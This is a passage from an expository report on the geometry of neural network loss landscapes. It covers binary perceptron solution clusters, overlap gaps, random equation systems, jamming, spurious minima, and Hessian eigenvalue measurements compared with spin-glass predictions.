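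Gong and Li name the low-temperature phase of the Random Energy Model as the prototype of this structure. The solutions are arranged similarly, but the loss around a solution behaves differently from the energy in that model, where flipping one spin of the ground state replaces the energy with an unrelated value. If one weight of the neuron above is flipped, it makes errors on about a dozen of the 500 examples, whereas a random weight setting gets about 250 wrong.

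### Algorithms that find solutions anyway

A search could in principle use these gradual changes in the loss, but standard methods get stuck. Zecchina and Perrupato describe exponentially many local minima that trap algorithms which imitate thermal motion. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) state in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* that the time simulated annealing needs to find a solution grows exponentially with $N$.

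Baldassi and colleagues list four fast heuristics that find solutions up to densities between about 0.69 and 0.75. The running time of these heuristics grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem, and some use only very simple updates to each weight.

Proven guarantees are weaker. Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that a method based on majority votes works below a density of 0.005, and Li, Schramm and Zhou reached 0.1 in 2025. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, raised this to 0.327 with an algorithm that fixes the weights one at a time, choosing $w_k$ using only the first $k$ inputs of each example. It chooses signs that tend to raise a running sum for each example, and its final stage favours the examples with the lowest sums. Jo and Lee also proved that no algorithm with the same restriction on inputs succeeds reliably above 0.367.

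The algorithm in Zhang and Li (2026), *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*, uses all the inputs from the start. It lets each weight take any value between $-1$ and 1, then moves the weights as far as possible in a random direction without breaking the conditions set by the examples. Many weights end at exactly $-1$ or 1, and the algorithm fixes these. After repeating this several times, it rounds the remaining weights to $-1$ or 1. Zhang and Li derived exact formulas for each repetition, and evaluating them numerically indicates that the method works at a density of 0.60.

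### Rare dense clusters

Baldassi and colleagues started from a solution found by the heuristics, at a density of 0.4 with 1,001 weights. They flipped single weights at random, keeping only flips that led to another solution. This walk travelled a distance proportional to $N$, whereas a walk from a typical solution usually could not take a single step.

Ordinary counting misses such solutions because isolated ones vastly outnumber them. Baldassi and colleagues therefore weighted each solution by its number of neighbours. Let $\mathcal N(W,d)$ be the number of solutions that differ from the solution $W$ in a fraction $d$ of the weights. They calculated

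$$\mathcal F(d,y) = -\frac{1}{Ny}\,\ln \sum_{W} \mathcal N(W,d)^{\,y},$$

where the sum runs over all solutions and $y$ sets the strength of the weighting. Suppose a million solutions have one neighbour each and a hundred others have a thousand each. With $y = 0$ the hundred make up 0.01% of the total weight. They make up 9% with $y = 1$ and 99% with $y = 2$.

The local entropy is $\frac{1}{N}\log \mathcal N(W,d)$. A typical solution has no others at small distances from it. With strong weighting, Baldassi and colleagues found solutions with positive local entropy at every small distance, for all densities below 0.833. Close to the centre of such a cluster of solutions, the local entropy is nearly as high as it would be with no examples, when every weight setting is a solution.

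Solutions can be this dense around a solution whose weighted sums are all well above zero. Suppose a neuron has 10,001 weights and every example has a sum of at least 21. Flipping ten weights lowers a sum by at most 20, so any ten weights can change sign without causing an error. That gives about $3\times10^{33}$ solutions ten flips away. But a typical solution has many examples with a sum of 1. Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, found a similar pattern in the symmetric model, where exponentially many ordinary solutions surround those that satisfy a stricter condition. Zecchina and Perrupato describe the clusters that algorithms reach as collections of smaller clusters, each around a solution with large sums.

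At densities up to about 0.77, the local entropy calculated by Baldassi and colleagues rises steadily with distance until it reaches the value for typical solutions. Above 0.77 the curve has impossible sections, so the calculation's assumptions fail. Baldassi and colleagues conjecture that the regions dense with solutions belong to one huge connected structure below this density and break into separate pieces above it. Zecchina and Perrupato conjecture that even the best algorithms fail above this density. The heuristics stop working at about 0.75, which is consistent with this second conjecture but does not prove it.

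| Examples per weight | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's algorithm works up to at least this density | proof |
| 0.60 | Zhang and Li's algorithm works | numerical evaluation of exact formulas |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | limits of the four fast heuristics | simulations |
| 0.77 | dense regions break up | conjecture |
| 0.833 | solutions cease to exist | proof |

Proofs now support parts of this explanation. Abbe, Li and Sly showed in 2022 that, at low density, a cluster of solutions connected by single weight flips spans almost the whole space of weight settings, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. Gong and Li proved that any such cluster contains only a tiny fraction of all solutions. In *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, Barbier (2026) calculated that long paths of closely spaced solutions exist in the symmetric model only below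 a critical density, in the range where local algorithms can train the neuron efficiently.

It is also necessary to show that algorithms don't find isolated solutions. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stable algorithm, whose output changes only slightly when the training set changes slightly, finds an isolated solution at most about 84% of the time. If it almost always finds some solution, it almost never finds an isolated one. To see why, suppose a stable algorithm reliably found isolated solutions. After a small change to the training set, the region around its old output would almost always contain exactly one solution. But two similar weight settings tend to satisfy the same examples, so the region contains two or more solutions too often for this to be true.

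*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) proves that, for algorithms that fix one weight at a time, the probability of ending at an isolated solution tends to zero. When only a few weights are left, the weights already fixed can lead to at most one isolated solution, so each remaining weight has only one correct sign. The algorithm must choose that sign before it sees the remaining inputs.

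The rare clusters also matter for performance on new data. Baldassi and colleagues generated labels with a "teacher", another binary perceptron, so there was a rule to learn. The solutions their heuristic found made fewer errors on new examples than typical solutions did. The teacher was isolated. They then trained multilayer networks with binary weights on the MNIST handwritten digits. These networks fitted the whole training set and reached a test error of 1.25% with about ten million weights. Random walks again showed that the solution was part of a large connected cluster.

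Adding weights can let algorithms reach such clusters. Zecchina and Perrupato review a network with a fixed random first layer and $N$ binary weights in the second, which learns from a teacher. As $N$ grows with the training set fixed, at first no setting of the weights fits the data. Beyond the interpolation threshold solutions exist, but the dense clusters are separate and none of the tested algorithms finds a solution. With still more weights, the clusters merge and the algorithms fit the data. Even then, most solutions are isolated and do badly on new data.

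### The overlap gap property

Conjectures about hard problems often rest on the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, this property holds when any two good solutions are either very similar or quite different, so that their overlap never lies in some middle range, say between 0.5 and 0.9.

To use the gap to show that a stable algorithm fails, one needs it to hold also between solutions of two different but related training sets. Suppose no two such solutions have an overlap between 0.5 and 0.9, and solutions of unrelated training sets have an overlap below 0.5. Take two unrelated training sets, A and B, and change A into B in many small steps. If the algorithm solves the training set at every step, the overlap between its current output and its output for A starts at 1 and ends below 0.5. A stable algorithm's output changes only a little at each step, so at some point the overlap must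 fall between 0.5 and 0.9. No pair of solutions has such an overlap, so the algorithm must fail on at least one of the training sets.

The isolation of typical solutions does not establish this property, because it must hold for all pairs of solutions. Zecchina and Perrupato say that solutions in the dense clusters of the binary perceptron violate it, and they conjecture that it appears only when those clusters break up.

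A proven overlap gap rules out only certain kinds of algorithms. Random systems of equations modulo 2 can have solutions in which many variables are frozen, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Gong and colleagues cite other easy optimisation problems that have the overlap gap property. Zhang and Li point out that known limits do not cover their algorithm, because the solution of a linear program can change abruptly when the data change slightly.

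Some of these limits are exact. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026, *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*) studied perceptrons that maximise a smooth score. They determined the best value that can be reached by any algorithm whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input, a class that includes many gradient-based methods. They used a version of the property that involves a branching family of solutions instead of a pair. No one has yet found the corresponding density for the binary perceptron.

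### How much depends on the weights being binary

A solution can be isolated only if there is a smallest possible change to a weight. Flipping a binary weight changes it by 2, which is enough to cause errors on the examples with the smallest sums. Real-valued weights can change by any amount. If a neuron with such weights has a positive sum on every example, the sums stay positive under small enough changes, so a region of other solutions surrounds the original one. The same is true of deep networks that classify every training example correctly with some margin. A theorem about isolated points therefore does not apply to these networks, although they could still have separate regions of solutions. Zecchina and Perrupato expect the geometry of continuous models to be even more complicated than that of binary ones.

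Fast algorithms can train a binary perceptron at low densities even though almost all of its solutions are isolated, so the solutions they find are not typical. This difference matters for continuous weights too. Choromanska and colleagues argue from the typical minima of the p-spin model, and their argument could fail if algorithms find atypical minima.

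## How the landscape changes with the number of weights per example

When weights are real numbers instead of $+1$ or $-1$, solutions can form continuous curves and surfaces. Whether they do depends largely on the number of training examples per weight, which does not appear in the p-spin version of a network's loss.

### One, two and three examples

Suppose a network has $N$ weights and $M$ training examples, and let $F_i(w)$ be its error on example $i$ when the weights are $w$. Fitting every example exactly means solving $M$ equations $F_i(w) = 0$ in $N$ unknowns. The squared loss is

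$$L(w) = \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i(w)^2 .$$

A single neuron with output $(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2$ has only two weights, so its solutions can be drawn in a plane. Let the first example have inputs $(1, 0)$ and correct output 1. The neuron fits it if $w_1^2 = 1$, so the solutions are two parallel lines, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 = -1$. A second example with inputs $(0, 1)$ and correct output 1 leaves only the four points $(\pm1, \pm1)$. A third with inputs $(\frac12, \frac12)$ and correct output $\frac12$ requires $w_1 + w_2$ to be about $1.41$ or $-1.41$. At the four points the sum is 2, 0 or $-2$, so no choice of weights fits all three examples.

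With three examples the landscape has four minima. Two of them lie at $(0.913, 0.913)$ and $(-0.913, -0.913)$ and have a loss of 0.083. The other two are still at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and have a loss of 0.125. Descent that starts near $(1,-1)$ stops there, although better weights exist.

In general, each equation removes one dimension, so $M$ equations in $N$ unknowns leave a solution set of dimension $N - M$ when $M < N$. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports Cooper's proof that the zero-loss weights of a large network form a set of this dimension.

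The slope of the loss explains why poor minima are rarer when there are few equations. It is

$$\nabla L = \sum_{i=1}^M F_i\, \nabla F_i ,$$

a sum of the errors' gradients, each multiplied by the error itself. If $M$ is at most $N$, the gradients usually point in independent directions, and the sum can be zero only if every error is zero. A critical point with positive loss then needs a coincidence among the gradients. With one example in the squaring neuron, this happens only on the line $w_1 = 0$, where the gradient itself is zero. If $M$ is greater than $N$, the gradients can't all be independent, and non-zero errors can cancel at ordinary points.

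The number of weights per example can be misleading, because several weights may act as one. The output $w_1w_2x$ of the two-weight network at the start of this report depends only on the product of the weights. The network can fit the example with input 1 and output 1, but it cannot also fit one with input 2 and output 4, even though it has two weights for two examples.

### Linear equations on a sphere

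Theorists replace the network's errors with random functions to calculate what happens when $M$ and $N$ are both large. They usually keep the unknowns on a sphere, which removes one more dimension from the solution set. In three dimensions, one linear equation describes a plane, which can cut the sphere in a circle. Two planes meet in a line, which can cross the sphere at two points. Three planes meet at a single point, which almost never lies on the sphere.

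Fyodorov and Tublin (2021), in *Optimization landscape in the simplest constrained random least-square problem*, used the Kac-Rice formula to calculate the average number of critical points of the squared loss when there are more linear equations than unknowns. They also found the ratio $M/N$ at which a system of $M$ equations in $N$ unknowns stops having solutions on the sphere.

This threshold has a simple form if every equation has the same target value $V_0$, measured in units of the typical size of the left-hand side. The solutions of the equations form a flat set, and each added equation moves that set further from the centre of the sphere. It misses the sphere altogether once $M/N$ exceeds

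$$\frac{1}{1 + V_0^2}.$$

With a target of 1, the system has solutions for up to half as many equations as unknowns.

Beyond the threshold, the minimum loss rises gradually from zero. A formula in *Solving systems of Random Equations via First and Second-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Montanari and Subag, 2023) gives the minimum loss per equation for this case as 0.086 when $M = N$ and 0.25 when $M = 2N$. As the number of equations grows, it approaches 1, which is the loss per equation at a point chosen without looking at the equations.

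### Nonlinear equations and broken solution sets

On a sphere, the solutions of linear equations form a single sphere, if there are any, but the solutions of a nonlinear equation can form several separate pieces. For example, on the unit sphere in three dimensions, the solutions of $x_1x_2x_3 = 0.1$ form four loops, one for each combination of signs that makes the product positive. As the target increases from 0.1, the loops shrink, and above about 0.192 there are no solutions.

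Kent-Dobias studied the same effect in large systems in *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, using the average Euler characteristic of the solution set. For an ordinary closed surface, the Euler characteristic is 2 for a sphere and falls by 2 with each handle, and the values for separate pieces add up. A large positive value therefore suggests many separate sphere-like pieces, while a large negative value suggests many holes.

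In one example, each equation sets a random cubic polynomial equal to 1, and the polynomial's value at a random point has a standard deviation of 0.71. As equations are added, Kent-Dobias's formulas give the following stages.

| Equations per unknown | Likely shape of the solution set |
|---|---|
| below 0.56 | many holes, but simple near its edges |
| 0.56 to 0.75 | many holes throughout |
| 0.75 to 1 | small separate pieces outnumber holes |
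| above 1 | no solutions |

The Euler characteristic does not fully determine a set's shape. A set with many small pieces may also contain one large connected piece, and some connected shapes have a large positive Euler characteristic too. Kent-Dobias's calculation agrees well with earlier work by Urbani, who proposed this kind of loss as a model of tissues whose cells leave no gaps. For quadratic equations with one equation for every four unknowns, Urbani's method put the highest solvable target at about 1.871, and Kent-Dobias's gives 1.867.

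The p-spin model corresponds to a single equation, because the points where one random polynomial equals $V_0$ are the configurations with a given energy. As $M/N$ goes to zero, the target value at which solutions disappear, once rescaled, becomes the ground-state energy. In the same limit, for polynomials of a single degree, the target value at which the solution set breaks up becomes the threshold energy.

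Kent-Dobias later calculated the average number of critical points of the squared loss, including those with positive loss. For cubic equations with a target of 1, the resulting formula predicts that typical critical points are saddles at every positive loss when there are fewer than 0.57 equations per unknown. Above this ratio, typical critical points with low positive loss are minima, so poor minima become common well before solutions disappear. If the target is zero, the change comes only when there are as many equations as unknowns. A few unusual samples can dominate these averages.

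### Solutions that algorithms can't find

A solution set can have very many dimensions and still be unreachable. Montanari and Subag added a random constant to each polynomial, which represents a random correct output. Without constant or linear terms, solutions exist with high probability as long as there are fewer equations than unknowns. For example, 1,000 cubic equations in 1,001 unknowns have about $3^{500}$ isolated solutions. With the constants, solutions can disappear at a much smaller number of equations.

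Montanari and Subag's algorithm first looks for a critical point closer to the centre of the sphere, then moves outward along directions in which the loss curves downward. They calculated the highest ratio of equations to unknowns at which it brings the loss per equation close to zero. In one of their examples, each equation contains a constant with variance 1 and a polynomial of degree 10 with variance 0.11. The algorithm works up to a ratio of about 0.35, while solutions exist up to about 0.41 according to Urbani's formulas. With 1,000 unknowns and 380 equations, the solutions form a set of 619 dimensions that the algorithm fails to reach. In a second example, with a polynomial of degree 3, both ratios are about 0.16.

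Montanari and Subag (2026), in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Solving Random Polynomial Equations*, proved that no algorithm whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input can do better. Between the two ratios, every such algorithm ends with a loss that is at least a fixed fraction of the loss at a random point. Like Huang, Sellke and Sun's proof for perceptrons, theirs uses a tree of related problems, in this case equation systems, and shows that an algorithm's outputs on them can't all have a loss below the limit. It is not known whether some other fast algorithm could succeed.

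In simulations with a related set of random functions, stochastic gradient descent came close to the loss that the theory gives for the best algorithm. Montanari and Subag also compared pairs of runs on the same equations. With few equations per unknown, the two runs ended at almost the same solution, but nearer the limit they ended at clearly different ones. The change was gradual for stochastic gradient descent.

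Montanari and Subag point out that the model of Choromanska and colleagues can't describe networks that can fit all their training data, because the probability that its lowest loss is exactly zero is zero. For a suitable choice of polynomials, though, it approximates Montanari and Subag's own model, a system of polynomial equations, when there are many more equations than unknowns. The p-spin claims about a band of minima above the global one are therefore most relevant to networks with far fewer weights than examples.

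Random polynomials are not networks, so Montanari and Subag also trained a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 400 adjustable weights to fit random labels of $+1$ and $-1$, varying the number of examples. They predicted the training loss using random functions whose correlations approximately match those of the network's errors. They had to leave out the linear part of the activation function because it depends on only 20 combinations of the 400 weights. The prediction was close to the measured loss when the network's output was small in scale. At two larger scales the agreement was worse, but the loss still rose with the number of examples as predicted.

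### Unfitted examples as touching particles

Exact equations are stricter than most classification tasks, where an output only has to be on the correct side by some margin. A second comparison from physics covers this case, using spheres in a box that repel one another only when they overlap. At low density the spheres can all avoid contact, so the energy is zero. At a critical density they jam, and some overlaps become unavoidable.

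Franz and Parisi first compared this transition with a perceptron. Each example rules out a cap of the sphere of possible weights. If the perceptron must classify with a margin of at least zero, each cap covers at least half the sphere and the loss is convex, so it has a single minimum even when no weights fit all the examples. A positive minimum loss therefore does not by itself make a landscape rough. With a negative margin, which tolerates small errors, the caps are smaller and the region outside them can have a complicated shape.

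Kent-Dobias counted the critical points for a margin of $-0.5$. With 2 examples per weight, critical points are most numerous at zero loss. With 5.1, they are most numerous at a positive loss, and with 7, the average number at zero loss is vanishingly small.

In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison to deep networks. Weights correspond to the positions of the particles, and examples to pairs of particles. An example is unfitted if the network does not classify it with the required margin, and it then corresponds to a pair in contact. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which example $i$ misses the margin. The loss is half the sum of $\Delta_i^2$ over the unfitted examples, divided by $M$. Apart from the division by $M$, this is also the energy of overlapping spheres.

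The comparison leads to a lower limit on the number of unfitted examples at a poor minimum. Apart from the factor $1/M$, the Hessian is

$$\sum_{\text{unfitted}} \nabla\Delta_i\, \nabla\Delta_i^{\mathsf T} \;+\; \sum_{\text{unfitted}} \Delta_i\, \nabla^2 \Delta_i .$$

Each term of the first sum curves the loss upward along one direction only. With $N_\Delta$ unfitted examples, this sum therefore acts on at most $N_\Delta$ directions. The second sum comes from the curvature of the network's own output, and a fraction $C_0$ of its eigenvalues are negative. At a minimum, the upward curvature from the first sum must cancel all this downward curvature, which is possible only if

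$$N_\Delta \ge C_0 N .$$

There can't be more unfitted examples than examples, so a network with more than $M/C_0$ weights has no minima with positive loss.

Geiger and colleagues measured $C_0$ as about 0.43 for a network with the smooth activation function tanh. A poor minimum in such a network with 10,000 weights would require at least 4,300 unfitted examples, so a training set of 2,000 could not produce one. In ReLU networks $C_0$ is one half, but the loss has kinks that can create a minimum even where the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. Between 21% and 25% of directions had such kinks, which lowers the required number of unfitted examples to about $N/4$, where $N$ is the number of weights, so about four weights per example are enough to rule out poor minima.

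This argument is heuristic and depends on several assumptions. Geiger and colleagues support the values of $C_0$ with measurements and, for ReLU networks on random data, a non-rigorous calculation. The argument also assumes that the weights keep affecting the output. If a bad initialisation makes the output the same for every example, poor minima are easy to produce in a network of any size. Finally, it assumes that identical inputs never have different labels.

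### Measured thresholds

To find the interpolation threshold, Geiger and colleagues started with a fully connected network wide enough to fit all its examples and reduced its width until training failed. The examples were random points on a sphere with random labels. The number of weights needed to fit the examples grew in proportion to the number of examples, if training was long enough. This number hardly depended on the depth of the network or the number of inputs.

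They then trained ReLU networks of three different depths, all with about 8,000 weights, for ten million steps. Up to 2.8 examples per weight, the networks fitted every example. Above 2.9, the number of unfitted examples per weight was about 0.75. So a network with 8,000 weights could fit about 22,400 random examples, but with slightly more, it failed to fit about 6,000. The networks still classified most of these correctly, but not by the required margin.

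The measured threshold corresponds to about 0.35 weights per example, less than a tenth of the four that the stability argument requires. Training therefore succeeds in networks much smaller than those for which the argument rules out poor minima. These networks can have fewer weights than examples because a well-classified example does not constrain small changes to the weights. Only the examples exactly at the margin, about 0.75 per weight, constrain the weights as equations would.

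The sudden jump in unfitted examples also distinguishes networks from spheres. Jammed spheres have exactly as many contacts as degrees of freedom, since moving two touching spheres sideways past each other always separates them, which makes the second sum in the Hessian entirely negative. Ellipses can jam with fewer contacts. Networks behave like ellipses, and at the threshold the remaining quarter of their directions are flat. Geiger and colleagues also found that the amounts by which examples miss or exceed the margin follow power laws near the threshold, which they take as a sign of a hierarchical landscape like that of some glasses. The roughness seen in spin glasses thus seems to be concentrated around and beyond the threshold.

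Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, repeated the experiment with MNIST digits. The network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the ten combinations of pixel values that vary most between images. Depth again made little difference, but the threshold differed from the one for random data, so the ratio of 2.8 is not a general constant. As the networks got wider, the error on new images fell, rose to a sharp peak at the threshold, then slowly fell again. Stopping training early removed the peak.

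### Poor minima in two-layer networks

Counting weights and examples is not enough to rule out poor minima in every network. In 2018, Safran and Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that two-layer ReLU networks can have spurious minima, which are local minima that are not global, even when the network can represent the correct function exactly. They trained a "student" network on examples from a "teacher" network of the same width. They also found evidence that widening the student simplifies the landscape.

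*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes these minima for the loss averaged over Gaussian inputs. It shows that the critical points depend only on the overlaps between the hidden units' weight vectors, and derives exact equations for these overlaps. The minima fall into families according to how many student units point away from the teacher unit they should match. The other student units change their length and direction to compensate, which brings the gradient to zero and keeps the misplaced units from turning around.

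Each family of minima has its own loss, so the losses of trained networks cluster at a few separate values. With 17 orthogonal teacher units, there are 136 ways to choose the mismatched pair and $17!$ ways to order the student units, which gives about $5 \times 10^{16}$ minima with the same loss.

Huang and colleagues ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starting points for a teacher with 17 hidden units. The table shows how often the student ended in each family.

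| Misplaced student units | Student with 17 units | 18 units | 19 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

Adding one unit removes the family of minima with one misplaced unit, because the old minimum becomes a saddle in the larger space of weights. Families with two or more misplaced units remain, in a new form that involves the extra unit. Widening the network therefore does not remove every poor minimum, but it makes descent much less likely to end in one. The exact percentages depend on the training method. In a separate comparison, plain gradient descent reached the global minimum in 13%, 64% and 78% of runs at the three widths, and a version that also trained the output weights reached it in 13%, 68% and 99%.

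These minima result from the symmetry between hidden units and from the way the units compensate for one another. Their origin differs from that of spin-glass minima, because the average loss over all inputs involves no random training set and so has no disorder from the data. Their losses also differ clearly from one another, whereas almost all minima of the p-spin model with three spins per term have energies in one narrow band.

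Averaging over all inputs also amounts to having unlimited examples, so the number of weights per example is zero in every column of the table. Adding two units still raises the success rate from 13% to 99.6%. The ratio of weights to examples determines whether a network can fit random labels, but if the data follow a rule, the network's width relative to the rule's complexity also matters.

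## Measurements of loss and curvature in trained networks

Experiments on real networks can test three predictions of the p-spin model. Critical points with higher loss should have more downward directions, repeated training runs on large networks should end in a narrow band of losses, and the Hessian at a minimum should have a semicircular spectrum above zero. The first two hold at least roughly, but they also hold on landscapes with no separate minima. The third has failed for every trained network whose spectrum researchers have measured.

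### Index and error at critical points

Bray and Dean calculated that almost all critical points of random functions lie close to a single curve, along which the share of downward directions rises with the error. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) were the first to test this prediction on neural networks, in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*.

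Gradient descent moves away from saddles, so the measurements used Newton's method, which divides the slope along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the eigenvalue and subtracts the result from the current position. For example, the function $5x^2 - y^2$ has a saddle at the origin. Its slope along $y$ is $-2y$ and the eigenvalue is $-2$, so Newton's method takes a step of $-y$. The step along $x$ is likewise $-x$, so the method lands exactly on the saddle, while gradient descent moves further away along $y$.

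Dauphin et al. (2014) trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10×10 pixels, then searched for critical points of the loss. For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half from points along the training path with a little noise added and half from random weights. For CIFAR-10 they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes over the data and searched from where each one stopped. On both datasets, critical points with higher error tended to have a larger fraction of negative Hessian eigenvalues. The distribution of eigenvalues shifted towards negative values as the error rose, as the theory predicts, but it was not exactly a semicircle and had a large peak at zero.

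Many of these searches began on or near a training path, so the points they found are not a random sample of all critical points. A rising curve also doesn't imply many minima, since the spherical model with two spins per term has such a curve but only two minima.

Dauphin and colleagues also designed a method that moves away from saddles by dividing the gradient's component along each Hessian eigenvector by the absolute value of the eigenvalue. On a network with seven hidden layers, stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. The new method continued from there and reached 0.57, against a previous best of 0.69. Stochastic gradient descent had probably stalled on a plateau near a saddle rather than in a poor minimum.

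### Repeated descents on spin glasses and networks

In *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014) compared where descent stops on spin-glass and neural network landscapes. For the spherical spin-glass model with $p = 3$, they ran gradient descent from 5,000 random starting points at each of several dimensions. The runs ended at scattered energies in low dimensions, but in a narrow band just above the threshold of $-1.633$ per dimension in high dimensions.

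To get a network with a known ground state, they trained a "teacher" with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units on half of the MNIST training set, then used its output probabilities as labels for the other half. A "student" network at least as large can copy the teacher exactly, so they reasoned that weights with zero cost must exist.

| Student's hidden layers | Training cost | Mistakes on 10,000 test images | Standard deviation of mistakes |
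|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.0183 | 326 | 11.3 |
| 250 and 150 | 0.0172 | 276 | 7.6 |
| 500 and 300 | 0.0170 | 265 | 6.6 |
| 1,200 and 1,200 | 0.0168 | 257 | 5.2 |

No student's cost reached zero, and Sagun and colleagues conjectured that the cost has a floor like the spin glass's threshold. But if the students' cost was cross-entropy, as the teacher's was, its minimum is above zero even for a student that copies the teacher perfectly. When the teacher gives two digits probabilities of 90% and 10%, for example, the minimum is 0.325. Some or all of the apparent floor near 0.017 may therefore come from the teacher's uncertainty. Sagun and colleagues also wrote that the two systems are "not mathematically analogous", because spins and weights are connected differently, and suggested that both are examples of a more general phenomenon.

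Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on 10×10 MNIST images. Each network started from its own random initialization and was trained for 200 passes over the data. They also ran 1,000 descents on spin glasses in dimensions from 25 to 500. In both systems, final values varied less as size increased, and small systems often ended at poor values.

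To check that the networks had not stopped at high-index saddles, they calculated the Hessian's eigenvalues for widths of 10 to 100, counting any smaller than 0.001 in magnitude as zero. Around 1% of the directions curved downward, which is roughly 28 of the about 2,750 directions in a network with 25 hidden units. Many of the end points were therefore not strict minima, though they were far from high-index saddles.

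### Why a narrowing spread is weak evidence

Spread can shrink with size even without minimisation. In the spherical p-spin model, the energy at a single random point has variance $N$, so the energy per dimension has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.2 in dimension 25 and 0.045 in dimension 500. The energies per dimension at the starting points of the descents are therefore already less spread out in higher dimensions.

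Something similar happens in networks. A wide hidden layer adds up the contributions of many units, so the random differences between runs partly average out. If the contributions varied independently, going from 25 units to 500 would reduce the relative spread by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5.

Widening a network may also make poor minima harder to reach, as it did in the teacher-student networks Huang and colleagues studied. The spread of losses fell in those networks because almost every run reached the same loss, whereas it falls in the spin glass because very many different minima have nearly equal energies. In the Random Energy Model, descents also end in a narrow band of energies per spin, but all of those energies are poor.

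The design of the 2015 experiment raises further doubts. The histograms show test loss, but the theory concerns the energy, which corresponds to training loss. Choromanska and colleagues also had to divide the network losses by a fitted function of width, because the typical loss changes with width in a way the theory does not predict. Finally, the networks had one hidden layer, and the corresponding spin glass has no band of minima.

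They also found that the correlation between training loss and test loss fell steadily with width:

| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

They conclude that searching for the global minimum is of little use for performance on new data. But the narrowing spread of training losses would by itself produce the same decline in the correlation between training and test loss. Suppose test loss equals training loss plus an independent random amount. If the spread of the training losses becomes 2.6 times smaller relative to the spread of that random amount, the correlation drops from 0.76 to 0.41, even though a given reduction in training loss still lowers test loss by the same amount on average.

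A better test is whether a gap above the lowest possible loss remains as networks grow, like the 1.4% gap in the spin-glass model with $p = 3$. Networks with enough weights reach zero loss on the training set, so they have no such gap.

### The eigenvalues of a trained network

At a typical minimum of the p-spin model, the Hessian eigenvalues follow a semicircle distribution whose lower edge is just above zero, but only about 0.17% of them are smaller than one hundredth of the largest.

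Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, calculated every eigenvalue of the Hessian for small networks and found that most were close to zero and a few were much larger. In networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, widening the hidden layer only added eigenvalues near zero. They then trained networks with 18 to 434 weights to separate two clusters of points, and each had two isolated large eigenvalues. Increasing the network size left these two in place, while making the clusters overlap more made them larger.

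A year later, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, varied the number of classes from 2 to 50. In ReLU networks, the number of large Hessian eigenvalues equaled the number of classes, or differed from it by one in some runs. Tanh networks often had no clear gap between the large eigenvalues and the rest, which made the large ones hard to count.

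Writing out the Hessian is impossible for larger networks. With 28 million weights, it has about $8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. But the product of the Hessian with a vector is the rate at which the gradient changes along that vector, and computing it takes only a few gradient calculations. The Lanczos algorithm starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, and estimates the distribution of eigenvalues from the results.

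Papyan (2018) used this method in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* and found the same pattern in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on several datasets, again with about as many outliers as classes. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) followed the spectrum through training in networks with over ten million weights in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start and disappeared within the first 1% of training steps. The outliers almost vanished in networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's activity using the current batch of examples. The pure p-spin model has no counterpart to this effect of architecture, because the energy alone determines its spectrum.

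The Hessian's structure explains much of the pattern. As in the comparison with jammed spheres, the Hessian is made up of two sums, the first from the gradients of the network's outputs and the second from the outputs' own curvature. Each example adds one direction of positive curvature to the first sum, or up to nine if there are ten classes. A network with 784 inputs, 70 hidden units and 10 outputs has 55,660 weights, so with 1,000 examples the first sum has at most 9,000 non-zero eigenvalues and at least 46,660 that are zero. The second sum multiplies each output's curvature by the slope of the loss, so for squared error it is zero when the network fits the data exactly.

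The outliers come from the first sum. Examples of one class have similar gradients, which reinforce one another along roughly one direction per class. When Papyan subtracted the part due to these class averages, the outliers disappeared. The second sum was never negligible in Papyan's networks and produced most of the spread in the bulk, the mass of eigenvalues near zero. Its eigenvalues were almost symmetric about zero. Their density fell as a power law with exponent about $-2.7$, so eigenvalues ten times larger were about 500 times rarer, whereas a semicircle ends at a sharp edge.

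### What near-zero eigenvalues mean for isolated minima

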